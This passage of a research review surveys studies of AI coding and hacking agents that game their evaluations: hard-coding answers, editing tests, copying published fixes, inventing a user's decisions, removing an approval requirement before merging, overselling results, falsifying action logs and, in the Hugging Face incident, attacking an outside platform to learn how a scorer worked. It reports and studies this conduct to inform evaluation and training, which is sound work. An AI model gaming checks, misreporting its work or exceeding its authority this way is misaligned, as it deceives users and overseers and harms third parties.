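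On the 145 problems with fair tests, cheating was rare. OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5) hard-coded answers or altered the tests on 0.7% of problems, Claude Code (running Sonnet 4) on 2.1%, and Google's Gemini CLI (running Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 0.7%. Claude Code also submitted "heuristic" solutions to 20.7% of the problems. These might solve small inputs properly but return a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues classed them as undesirable but not as reward hacking; counting them would raise Claude Code's rate about tenfold. On the other nine problems, the tests rejected some correct answers. Codex hard-coded answers to four of these, Claude Code to three and Gemini CLI to two.

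The held-out tests were mediocre at detecting reward hacking. Of the fourteen submissions that passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one, seven were reward hacks, three were heuristics and four were honest mistakes, such as a program that ran too slowly. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed every test. Some attempts at hard-coding failed even the visible tests, so comparing visible and held-out results could not reveal them. The check for edited files mostly caught Gemini deleting the test script after its program had passed, apparently to tidy up.

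GPT-5 did better as a judge. On the fair problems, it raised one false alarm and missed no known cheats. Gabor and colleagues concluded that held-out tests added little to the judge, and left those tests out when they later tested ten models in a common set-up.

I would not generalise this very far, and neither do they, because there were only 12 confirmed cases and nobody reviewed most of the unflagged submissions. The held-out tests were also a random sample from the same suite as the visible ones, so both had the same gaps. Tests written to combine features, like those in SpecBench, may catch more. Contest programs are also short. In a study by Zhong and colleagues, Claude models looking for known cheats caught 86% to 89% on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where a change can involve several files.

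A shortcut can also be in the data. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave agents tables of numbers and asked them to predict a target value for each row. In one task the rows come from sources such as users or devices, and row $x$ from source $e$ has the target

$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}.$$

An agent can learn the first term from the numbers in the row. The offset $b_e$ is arbitrary, but the same sources appear in the training data and the public test, so the agent can recover the offset by looking up each source's earlier values. A hidden test set contains only new sources, so the lookup doesn't work there. Two AI judges, which also saw the hidden test scores, decided whether each final solution relied on the lookup.

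Across seven agents, the judges classed 57.1% of the results as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate (76.1%) and Kimi K2.5 the lowest (20.8%). Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs where both judges found cheating. In half of all runs, the instructions asked only for a high public score. A user might reasonably dispute the reward hacking label in those runs, because looking up a known customer's history is ordinary practice when the future customers will be the same people. The label is harder to dispute in the other half, where the instructions warned against such shortcuts and the rate was still 54.0%.

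### Loopholes within the agent's reach

AI judges make mistakes, and human review is slow. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by planting loopholes and automatically recording any use of them. The paper adds a simulated file system to 21 text games from the TextArena collection, including Wordle and Battleship. Depending on the game, the file system contains a file with the answer, game code with an exploitable bug, or the opponent's instructions.

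On average, the 12 models used a loophole in 17.2% of attempts, where an attempt was three games in a row. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate (8.5%) and Grok 4.1 Fast the highest (28.5%). Rates also differed widely between loopholes. Grok read the hidden answers in 56.3% of attempts but never edited an opponent's instructions. GLM-5.1 read the answers in 10% of attempts and its opponent's instructions in 60%.

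Knowing for certain what an agent did doesn't establish why it did it. The rules of the games did not forbid opening other files, so an agent may have opened them out of curiosity, and a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. Roth and colleagues reply that some agents acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them. In runs of ten Wordle games, an agent that had cheated once almost always cheated again, which is also hard to explain by chance. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) extends the method to Terminal Bench, a set of realistic coding and command-line tasks.

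Loopholes also occur without anyone planting them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) copies the set-up of many public benchmarks, in which grading scripts and leftover files sit in the same workspace as the task. The agents processed data, investigated logs, sped up programs and reconstructed records. Thaman then used fixed rules to search the log of each run for exploits. In one run, OpenAI's o3 copied the answers from a file of grading data it had found. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand, disagreed with three of the flags and found no missed exploits.

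Exploit rates for the 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, had a rate of only 0.6%. After the initial training, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. The 95% intervals are 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero, so the difference is far too large to be chance, and it appeared in all four types of task. Because all the later training differed, the comparison cannot show that reinforcement learning was the cause, though Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in four other pairs of models.

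Thaman then hardened the environment by protecting the grading files, removing files the agent did not need, verifying intermediate steps and randomising intermediate outputs. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed correctly hardly changed (83.2% to 82.8%). Protecting the grading process was the most effective single measure, cutting exploits by 41.5%. The rules may have missed some exploits, which would account for part of the fall, and Thaman expects hardening to become less effective as models find subtler ones. Even so, this is probably the most useful result of these experiments for anyone running agents, because it required no change to the models.

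### The newest models

Most of the models in these experiments are now out of date. The best current figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

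| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the two Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. InternetUA also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

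An average over 25 scenarios can hide a problem concentrated in one of them. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, about the same as the two Claude models, and so would a model that cheated in one of every 25 runs of each scenario. A user whose work resembled the one bad scenario would encounter cheating far more often with the first model.

Gray Swan also interprets cheating broadly. In an example from Faisal, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using, and reported nothing. That is closer to AISI's definition of cheating, which covers actions outside the task's scope, than to fooling a test. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes the rates more trustworthy in one respect, but outsiders can't examine the items.

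### Why the rates cannot be ranked across benchmarks

The experiments count different things.

| Experiment | What counts as cheating | What the rate is a share of | Reported rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, ImpossibleBench | Passing tests that contradict the specification | Tasks | About 0% to 92% for GPT-5, depending on the tasks, the tools and the prompt |
| Gabor and colleagues, EvilGenie | Hard-coding answers or altering tests | Problems | 0.7% to 2.1% with fair tests, 22% to 44% with unfair ones |
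| Prasad and colleagues, BaitBench | Submitting a solution that relies on a shortcut in the data | Judges' verdicts on runs | 20.8% to 76.1% |
| Roth and colleagues, TextArena | Using a planted loophole | Attempts of three games | 8.5% to 28.5% |
| Thaman, Reward Hacking Benchmark | Taking a logged action that matches a rule for exploits | Separately scored steps or chains of steps | 0% to 13.9% |
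| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, eight settings | Depends on the setting | Runs, or a difference between two groups of runs | Highest for Grok 4, lowest for Claude models |
| Gray Swan, tracker | Cheating to complete an ordinary task | Runs, averaged over scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8% |

The unit alone can change a rate several times over. If the games in TextArena were independent, a rate of 17.2% per three games would correspond to

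$$1 - (1 - 0.172)^{1/3} \approx 0.061,$$

or about 6% per game. The real figure is probably higher, because agents that cheat once tend to continue, but it could not be more than 17.2%.

A measured rate also depends on more than the agent's willingness to cheat. Leaving false alarms aside, it is roughly

$$\Pr(\text{notices}) \times \Pr(\text{uses} \mid \text{notices}) \times \Pr(\text{detected} \mid \text{uses}),$$

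where the terms are the chances that the agent notices a shortcut, that it then uses it, and that the experiment detects this. A benchmark with obvious loopholes raises the first term, and one with a weak detector lowers the last. A model with a rate of 5% on one benchmark may therefore be more willing to cheat than a model with 20% on another.

Even the ranking of models by cheating rate can reverse from one test to another. In the text games, Kimi K2.5 cheated twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6 (19.0% of attempts against 9.5%). On BaitBench, Kimi's rate was only 20.8%, against Sonnet's 69.4%. Kimi recorded no experiments in more than half of its BaitBench runs, but in the runs where it did, its rate was 46.8%, still below Sonnet's overall rate.

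Small differences between tasks also affect how often a model cheats. With tools available, GPT-5 cheated on about 0% of ImpossibleBench's contest problems, but it hard-coded answers to four of the nine EvilGenie problems with unfair tests. Gabor and colleagues suggest that a model may be more likely to hard-code an answer that is correct but arbitrary than one that is wrong.

### What warnings achieve

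Telling an agent not to cheat can greatly reduce cheating, but the effect varies by model and task. On the conflicting contest problems in ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. The same change lowered o3's rate from above 85% to 33%. On the longer SWE-bench tasks, a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

The effects were mostly smaller in other experiments. A warning against data shortcuts reduced the average cheating rate on BaitBench by 6.2 points. Much of that drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 8.3 points more often with the warning. Prasad and colleagues also asked agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it, which made no difference. In the text games, forbidding cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it, and telling a model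 that its existence depended on winning had little effect. Rogero notes that agents sometimes mention an instruction not to cheat in their reasoning and break it anyway.

The strict prompt in ImpossibleBench forbade cheating and gave the agent an alternative, which was to stop and explain the faulty test. Zhong and colleagues tested this further by letting agents end a task and ask for human help. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. In the setting with the empty file, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told agents to skip any task they could not solve. The cheating rate dropped below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. The same kind of option reduced cheating less on the contest problems with a wrong test.

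Giving an agent the option to stop is easy, and the evidence for it is better than the evidence for general warnings, but it only helps when the agent recognises that it is stuck. Whoever writes a specific warning must already know the loophole. Efroni designed the Terminal Bench experiments partly to test whether a warning also prevents exploits it does not mention.

### Whether more capable models cheat more

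Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Gabor and colleagues found no clear overall trend over time, but cheating declined among Anthropic's reasoning models. On Gray Swan's tracker, some of the most capable models available have the lowest rates.

Much of the disagreement arises because some tasks have an honest solution and others don't. A more capable agent is better at finding shortcuts, so on an impossible task, greater capability can only help it cheat. On a solvable task, a more capable agent also needs shortcuts less, and if the task is easy enough, this usually outweighs its greater skill at finding them.

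The experiments on difficulty support this explanation. Thaman made tasks harder by adding data and tightening limits, while leaving the shortcuts unchanged. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though Sonnet's increase on its own could be due to chance. In longer chains of tasks, rates also jumped at the fifth step, the first that the agent could not check for itself. Roth and colleagues found more cheating in harder versions of most games. On BaitBench, the cheating rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000, probably because more data made the honest pattern easier to find.

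ImpossibleBench appears to contradict this, since agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. But none of those versions could be solved honestly, however hard the original task was. Zhong and colleagues also point out that an agent may need to understand a large project before it can cheat on it.

If this explanation is right, a falling rate of cheating on a fixed set of problems is weak evidence that models have become more honest, because they may instead have become good enough to solve those problems. Gabor and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. How a company trains its models also matters. In Thaman's experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks (88.5% and 87.9%), but Opus never used an exploit and o3 did so 11.8% of the time.

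### What a low rate leaves open

Some of the uncertainty is statistical. Thaman observed no exploits by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the standard tasks, but the 95% interval for its exploit rate extends to about 1.3%. An agent with that rate would cheat about 13 times in 1,000 tasks, and a large company might give it 1,000 tasks in a day.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave better than usual. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues searched for remarks showing such recognition and found them only occasionally. This gives a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without writing so, and most of the companies reveal only summaries of their models' reasoning or none of it. They also cite an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to remark that it was being tested sometimes made it behave worse. Recognition could conceivably raise the rate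 of cheating instead, if a model takes a planted loophole to be part of the puzzle. A rate measured in a recognisable test is therefore an uncertain guide to ordinary work.

Nearly all of these experiments also test agents one at a time. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied 20,111 agents, based on six models, that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and the rate was 94% when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The effect carried over to new problems with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no submissions. Agents that rarely cheat alone may therefore cheat often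 in a team, and a cheat that a verifier rejects can still lead other agents to cheat if it stays in the shared record.

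## Cheating in real evaluations and everyday use

Organisations that test AI models for other purposes, such as measuring how well they write software, also find cheating. Most cases come from tests, but a few studies cover ordinary work. Nobody planted the loopholes or knew beforehand what the cheating would look like, so the reported rates depend heavily on who labelled the cases and how.

### Hacking tests at the AI Security Institute

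In July 2026, AISI published a study of cheating in its tests of hacking ability. In each test, a model has to find a "flag", a secret string of letters and numbers, inside a simulated computer system. Hacking is not cheating in itself, since the tests are meant to measure it. AISI's definition of cheating included looking up the solution online, attacking a machine that was not the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

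All five models tried to cheat, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's rate comes from 67 of 475 runs, so its margin of error is about three percentage points either way. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview probably is not.

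An AI judge read each run's trajectory and labelled both individual actions and the run as a whole. AISI revised the judge several times to reduce false alarms. To estimate how many cases it missed, AISI tested it on cases that people had found by hand. AISI describes the rates as lower bounds because the judge may miss some attempts, but this holds only if it misses more runs than it wrongly flags.

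AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and concluded that the way a company trains its models has a large influence on cheating. A sample of five models from two companies is too small to settle the question, but the result fits the mixed findings of the experiments in the previous section.

AISI had misconfigured one test, which made it impossible to complete. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually went well beyond the task, running code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure systems. Researchers had already seen agents cheat on tasks they had deliberately made impossible, but this test was impossible because of an ordinary mistake.

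### Asking the model whether it cheated

When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often mentioned the action but said the rules allowed it.

Some of those answers may have been sincere. A model that misread the rules and thought an action was allowed will sincerely say that it did nothing prohibited. Because the same misreading causes the cheating and hides it, self-reports can miss cheating even if the model never lies. Similarly, an agent that misreads a specification can write tests that share its mistake.

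A simple calculation shows how little a denial is worth. Suppose a model cheats in 12% of runs, admits it half the time and never confesses to cheating that did not happen. Among the runs where it denies cheating, the share in which it cheated is

$$\frac{0.12 \times 0.5}{0.12 \times 0.5 + 0.88} \approx 0.064.$$

The denial lowers the chance of cheating from 12% to about 6%. An admission is much better evidence than a denial, so asking may still be a useful way to find some cases with little effort.

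The models' written reasoning also did not always reveal cheating. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because the model determines how much it writes before each action. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. In other cases, a model's reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action anyway.

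More pointed questions may get better answers. In 2025, METR showed OpenAI's o3 one of the model's own plans for cheating and asked whether it adhered to the user's intention. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reports that o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten, although on some other tasks it reliably defended what it had done. But this approach requires someone to have already found the suspicious plan.

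### METR's findings on o3 in 2025

METR tested o3's capabilities on software and AI research tasks. On HCAST, a large collection of software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and on one of those problems o3 eventually cheated in every run. On RE-Bench, o3 could see the whole scoring function, which may have drawn its attention to the function and made it easier to get around. METR points out that the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

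Asking o3 not to cheat did little to stop it. In one task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of 20 runs with the original instructions and in 95% when it was asked to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended, though with so few runs the increase could be chance. People who did METR's tasks also had a financial reason to score well, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

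METR found suspicious runs either by looking for implausibly high scores or by having another model read the output, and people then reviewed the runs that came up. To see how much these methods missed, METR tried both on one set of runs by an older Claude model. Both found the same two cases, the AI reader found two more, and the search for high scores found one more. Ecologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap. If the two methods missed cases independently, the estimated total would be

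$$\frac{4 \times 3}{2} = 6,$$

compared with the five they found between them. The numbers are tiny, and subtle cheating would probably escape both methods, so the true total may be higher.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covered newer and more capable agents. METR had access to the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to finish it, as summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026). Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

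One of the highest cheating rates came from MirrorCode, in which an agent must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Rogero quotes the report's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. It leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded the task's limits and engaged in some form of deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the record of what it had done, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

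This last result offers only limited reassurance, because an agent that erased its tracks would be less likely to appear in the catalogue. The catalogue is also a poor basis for comparing companies. METR took 24 of the cases from public documents, and 21 of those came from Anthropic's own reports on its models, which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes. METR chose another 18 as the most interesting of more than 100 cheating solutions it had found in its own tests. A Claude model then ranked the cases by severity, sometimes from a very brief description.

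### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

In June 2026, cheating made one of METR's main measurements, the 50% time horizon, almost unusable. This is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

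The estimate depended on how METR counted these runs. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a 16-hour task. It cheats in four, and of the other six, three succeed and three fail. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30%, which suggests a time horizon below 16 hours. If it counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than 16 hours. If the evaluator discards the runs with cheating, the rate is 50% and the horizon is about 16 hours.

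For Sol, METR (2026) reported these results:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks measure reliably |

None of the three ways of scoring Sol's cheating attempts is satisfactory. Sol might have been able to complete some of the tasks honestly, so counting every attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting the attempts as successes gives Sol credit for work it did not do. Discarding them would be reasonable if Sol had cheated at random, but doing so left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for an estimate this high.

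METR said that none of the figures was a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR, an independent evaluator, therefore had to rely partly on evidence from the company whose model it was evaluating. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR said this did not change its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

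Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR added that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could worry it more, because a model might have learned to avoid detection. By December 2026, OpenAI's newer models had the lowest cheating rates on Gray Swan's tracker. Better training could explain this, but the rates alone cannot rule out better concealment.

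### Old logs at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

In late 2025, CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, instead searched the logs of evaluations it had already run. Its definition of cheating depends on what the evaluator intended. CAISI's *Background* explains that an unintended solution spoils the measurement whether or not the model broke a stated rule or understood that it was doing wrong. With this definition, CAISI doesn't have to guess at a model's motives, but it can label a model a cheat because the evaluator left something out of the instructions.

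CAISI found few successful cases:

- Cybench consists of hacking challenges from past competitions, and many of the solutions are online. On 40 of these challenges, GPT-5 succeeded three times by finding a published solution, and o3 did so once.
- On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench, o3 twice read a newer version of the code in which someone had already fixed the fault. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five tasks with code that satisfied the tests but would clearly not work as a real repair.
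- CVE-Bench asks agents to use a particular security flaw to produce some effect on a server. On 15 tasks, several models produced the effect without using the flaw.

In CVE-Bench, different models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, which means that much of the problem was in how those tasks were set up. Ranking the models by how often they used the loopholes would not have shown this. CVE-Bench's developers have since closed several of the loopholes.

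Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI examined for guessing on Cybench tried to guess a flag at least once, and none guessed correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, some models edited the tests, which had no effect because the scoring system restores the original tests before grading. The low rate of successful cheating therefore partly reflects CAISI's precautions.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* says that AI reviewers searched the logs because there were too many for people to read. People then confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. These cases are fairly trustworthy as examples, but the AI reviewers may have missed others, and people did not check the failed attempts to the same standard.

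### Solutions copied from the web

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found far more copying in June 2026. It studied SWE-bench Pro, another collection of real bugs that developers have since fixed. An AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and judged whether the agent had worked out each fix itself or found an existing one. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that 63% of the successful fixes copied a known solution. Most of the copied solutions came from the public web, and some from the project's own history, which still contained the later fix.

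The auditor did not know which runs had passed, so a good score could not influence its verdict. Jain gives no error rate for the auditor, but a second experiment that did not rely on its judgement supports the general finding. In that experiment, Cursor removed the project history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark again.

| Model | Usual score | Score with restricted access |
|---|---|---|
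| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. The GPT models generally lost less than the newest Claude models, so the problem did not get worse with newer models at every company.

The two experiments together suggest that copying a solution often saved effort and did not conceal an inability to find one. If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes were copies, it copied the solution to about

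$$0.63 \times 87.1\% \approx 55\%$$

of all the tasks. Yet its score fell by only 14 points when copying became difficult. It could apparently solve about three-quarters of the copied tasks without the answer, assuming that the audited runs were typical and that the restrictions closed off most of the copying.

Whether this is cheating depends on the purpose of the test. A programmer who finds that someone has already fixed a fault should normally use the fix, and Jain accepts that some benchmarks should allow this. But the higher score would mislead someone choosing an agent for private software, where no published fix exists. Cursor has a commercial interest and uses the audit to recommend benchmarks like its own, but its own model lost the most points on this benchmark, so it is less likely to have designed the audit to embarrass competitors.

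### What agents do in ordinary coding sessions

Most of the findings so far come from tests, although METR believes that most of the 24 cases it took from public documents happened in real use. Rogero cites a study by Transluce, an AI research organisation, as evidence that cheating also occurs outside tests. Transluce examined 8,600 coding sessions from a public dataset and its own staff.

One was *overselling*, leading the user to believe that the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the agent's own evidence supports. The other was *monitor evasion*, weakening or skipping a review without the user's permission. In the public dataset, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling and 1.9% contained severe monitor evasion. At these rates, a team that runs 50 sessions a day would have about one severe case of each kind every day.

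In one case, an agent was supposed to interview the user and record the decisions in a file for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up a decision for each one and saved them all as the user's choices. The user found out only after wondering where the answers had come from. No test had failed, and the other agents would have had no reason to question the file.

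Another agent needed someone else's approval before it could add its changes to a project. It removed the approval requirement, added the changes and then restored the requirement. The user had seen only a message that the automated checks had passed and that the agent was merging the work.

Transluce used Claude Opus 5 to label the sessions. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued the opposite case for every session labelled severe and decided whether to overturn the label. People reviewed samples and rewrote the instructions where the models went wrong. The instructions told the judge to call a case severe only if the session contained strong evidence. Severe labels are therefore probably right more often than not, but the judge will have missed cases where the agent simply left something out.

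The rates may not apply to other users. One person's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that person had set unusually detailed review rules. Many sessions had no review process to evade, which lowers the average rate. A company with strict review rules could see a higher rate just because its agents have more rules to break.

OpenAI has also estimated how often its agents misbehave in ordinary work. Before releasing Sol, it took real conversations with an earlier model and had Sol respond instead, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In about one in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as inventing research results. OpenAI's figure and Transluce's measure different things, so the gap between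 them does not show that Sol behaved better than the agents in Transluce's study. Both figures are far below the rates on the hardest tests, probably because agents can complete most everyday tasks without cheating.

### The Hugging Face incident and the check that did not exist

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, largely to get past a check that OpenAI had never put in place.

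The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that many agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw did not give them a way in.

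OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted those flags.

The agents expected the scorer to reject flags they hadn't obtained through the intended flaw. Some had read the benchmark's published paper and code, which required an agent to submit the correct flag and to have obtained it through that flaw. They concluded that the scorer would read their trajectories and disqualify any agent that had found the flag another way. They called an agent that had already seen such a flag "poisoned". But OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only whether the flag was correct.

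The agents therefore spent days trying to make their results look legitimate. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, tamper with the scorer and alter the records of their own actions. Some deliberately ended their runs to find out how the scoring worked and pass the information to others. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and METR concluded that their main motive was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, but it also says that many continued the attack days after they had the correct flag, and that all of this was "for no improvement on evaluation score".

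The incident shows two weaknesses in verification. The published benchmark described a stricter check than the one OpenAI ran, so anyone who relied on the description would have trusted a pass too much. The agents also believed that someone would examine their methods, which led them to try to hide the cheat rather than stop. Agents can therefore game a check on trajectories, just as they can game a test suite, if they know about the check and can access the records.

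In about 7% of the trajectories METR examined, an agent had falsified the record by making it appear that it ran one command when it had run another. These attempts were small and easy to notice, and the agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the same inquiry in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Even so, nearly every study described above relies on trajectories being accurate.

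The conditions were unusual. An unreleased model did most of the work, and Greenblatt estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for roughly 5% of the activity. The agents worked on each task for an exceptionally long time, without the safeguards OpenAI uses for customers. OpenAI later tested the model with its normal ChatGPT software and instructions, and the tendency to attack computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. Some agents also saw the messages, judged the attack to be wrong and left.

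METR's investigation was only partly independent. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 trajectories. These were so long that the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and METR describes those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions without the report saying so. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Its evidence about what the agents under investigation believed comes from their own messages and reasoning. It relies on OpenAI for the fact that the second check did not exist.

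## What training against a flawed check does to a model

AISI concluded from its hacking tests that how a company trains its models strongly influences how often they cheat. Part of the reason is that companies often train models on the same kinds of check that agents later cheat on. A faulty test suite used to approve a program may let one bad program through, but when a company uses the suite as a training reward, the fault changes the model, which may then take shortcuts on unrelated work.

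### How a rewarded shortcut spreads

Reinforcement learning makes attempts that score above average more likely and the others less likely. The score contains no information about how the model achieved it.

Suppose a company trains a coding agent on a hard task. In 90% of attempts the agent tries to solve the task honestly, and in 10% it takes a shortcut, such as hard-coding the expected answers. Honest attempts pass the tests 30% of the time and shortcuts 90% of the time, so the average reward is

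$$0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.36.$$

Shortcuts score 0.54 above the average and honest attempts 0.06 below it. A simple training rule multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by one plus its difference from the average. After one round, shortcuts make up $0.10 \times 1.54 = 15.4\%$ of attempts and honest attempts $0.90 \times 0.94 = 84.6\%$. The table shows what happens if the company keeps training this way, assuming that every honest pass is a real solution and that no shortcut is.

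| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the shortcut | Attempts that pass the tests | Attempts that solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 36% | 27% |
| 1 | 15% | 39% | 25% |
| 5 | 62% | 67% | 11% |
| 10 | 99% | 89% | 0.3% |

The pass rate improves throughout, so a company that watched only this number would think the training was going well.

If $p$ is the share of shortcuts, $r_s$ and $r_h$ are the average rewards for shortcuts and honest attempts, and $\eta$ is the learning rate (1 in the example), each round changes $p$ by

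$$\Delta p = \eta\, p(1-p)(r_s - r_h).$$

A shortcut therefore spreads whenever it scores better than honest work. If the agent never tries it, $p$ is zero and stays there. Making the shortcut rare only delays its spread, since one that starts at 1% reaches 10% after five rounds and then follows the table. The delay can still matter, because real agents also get better at honest work. If honest attempts began passing more than 90% of the time before the shortcut became common, the shortcut's share would start to fall. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this sort of effect "rich-get-richer", in which what a model learns can depend on which strategies it happens to try early.

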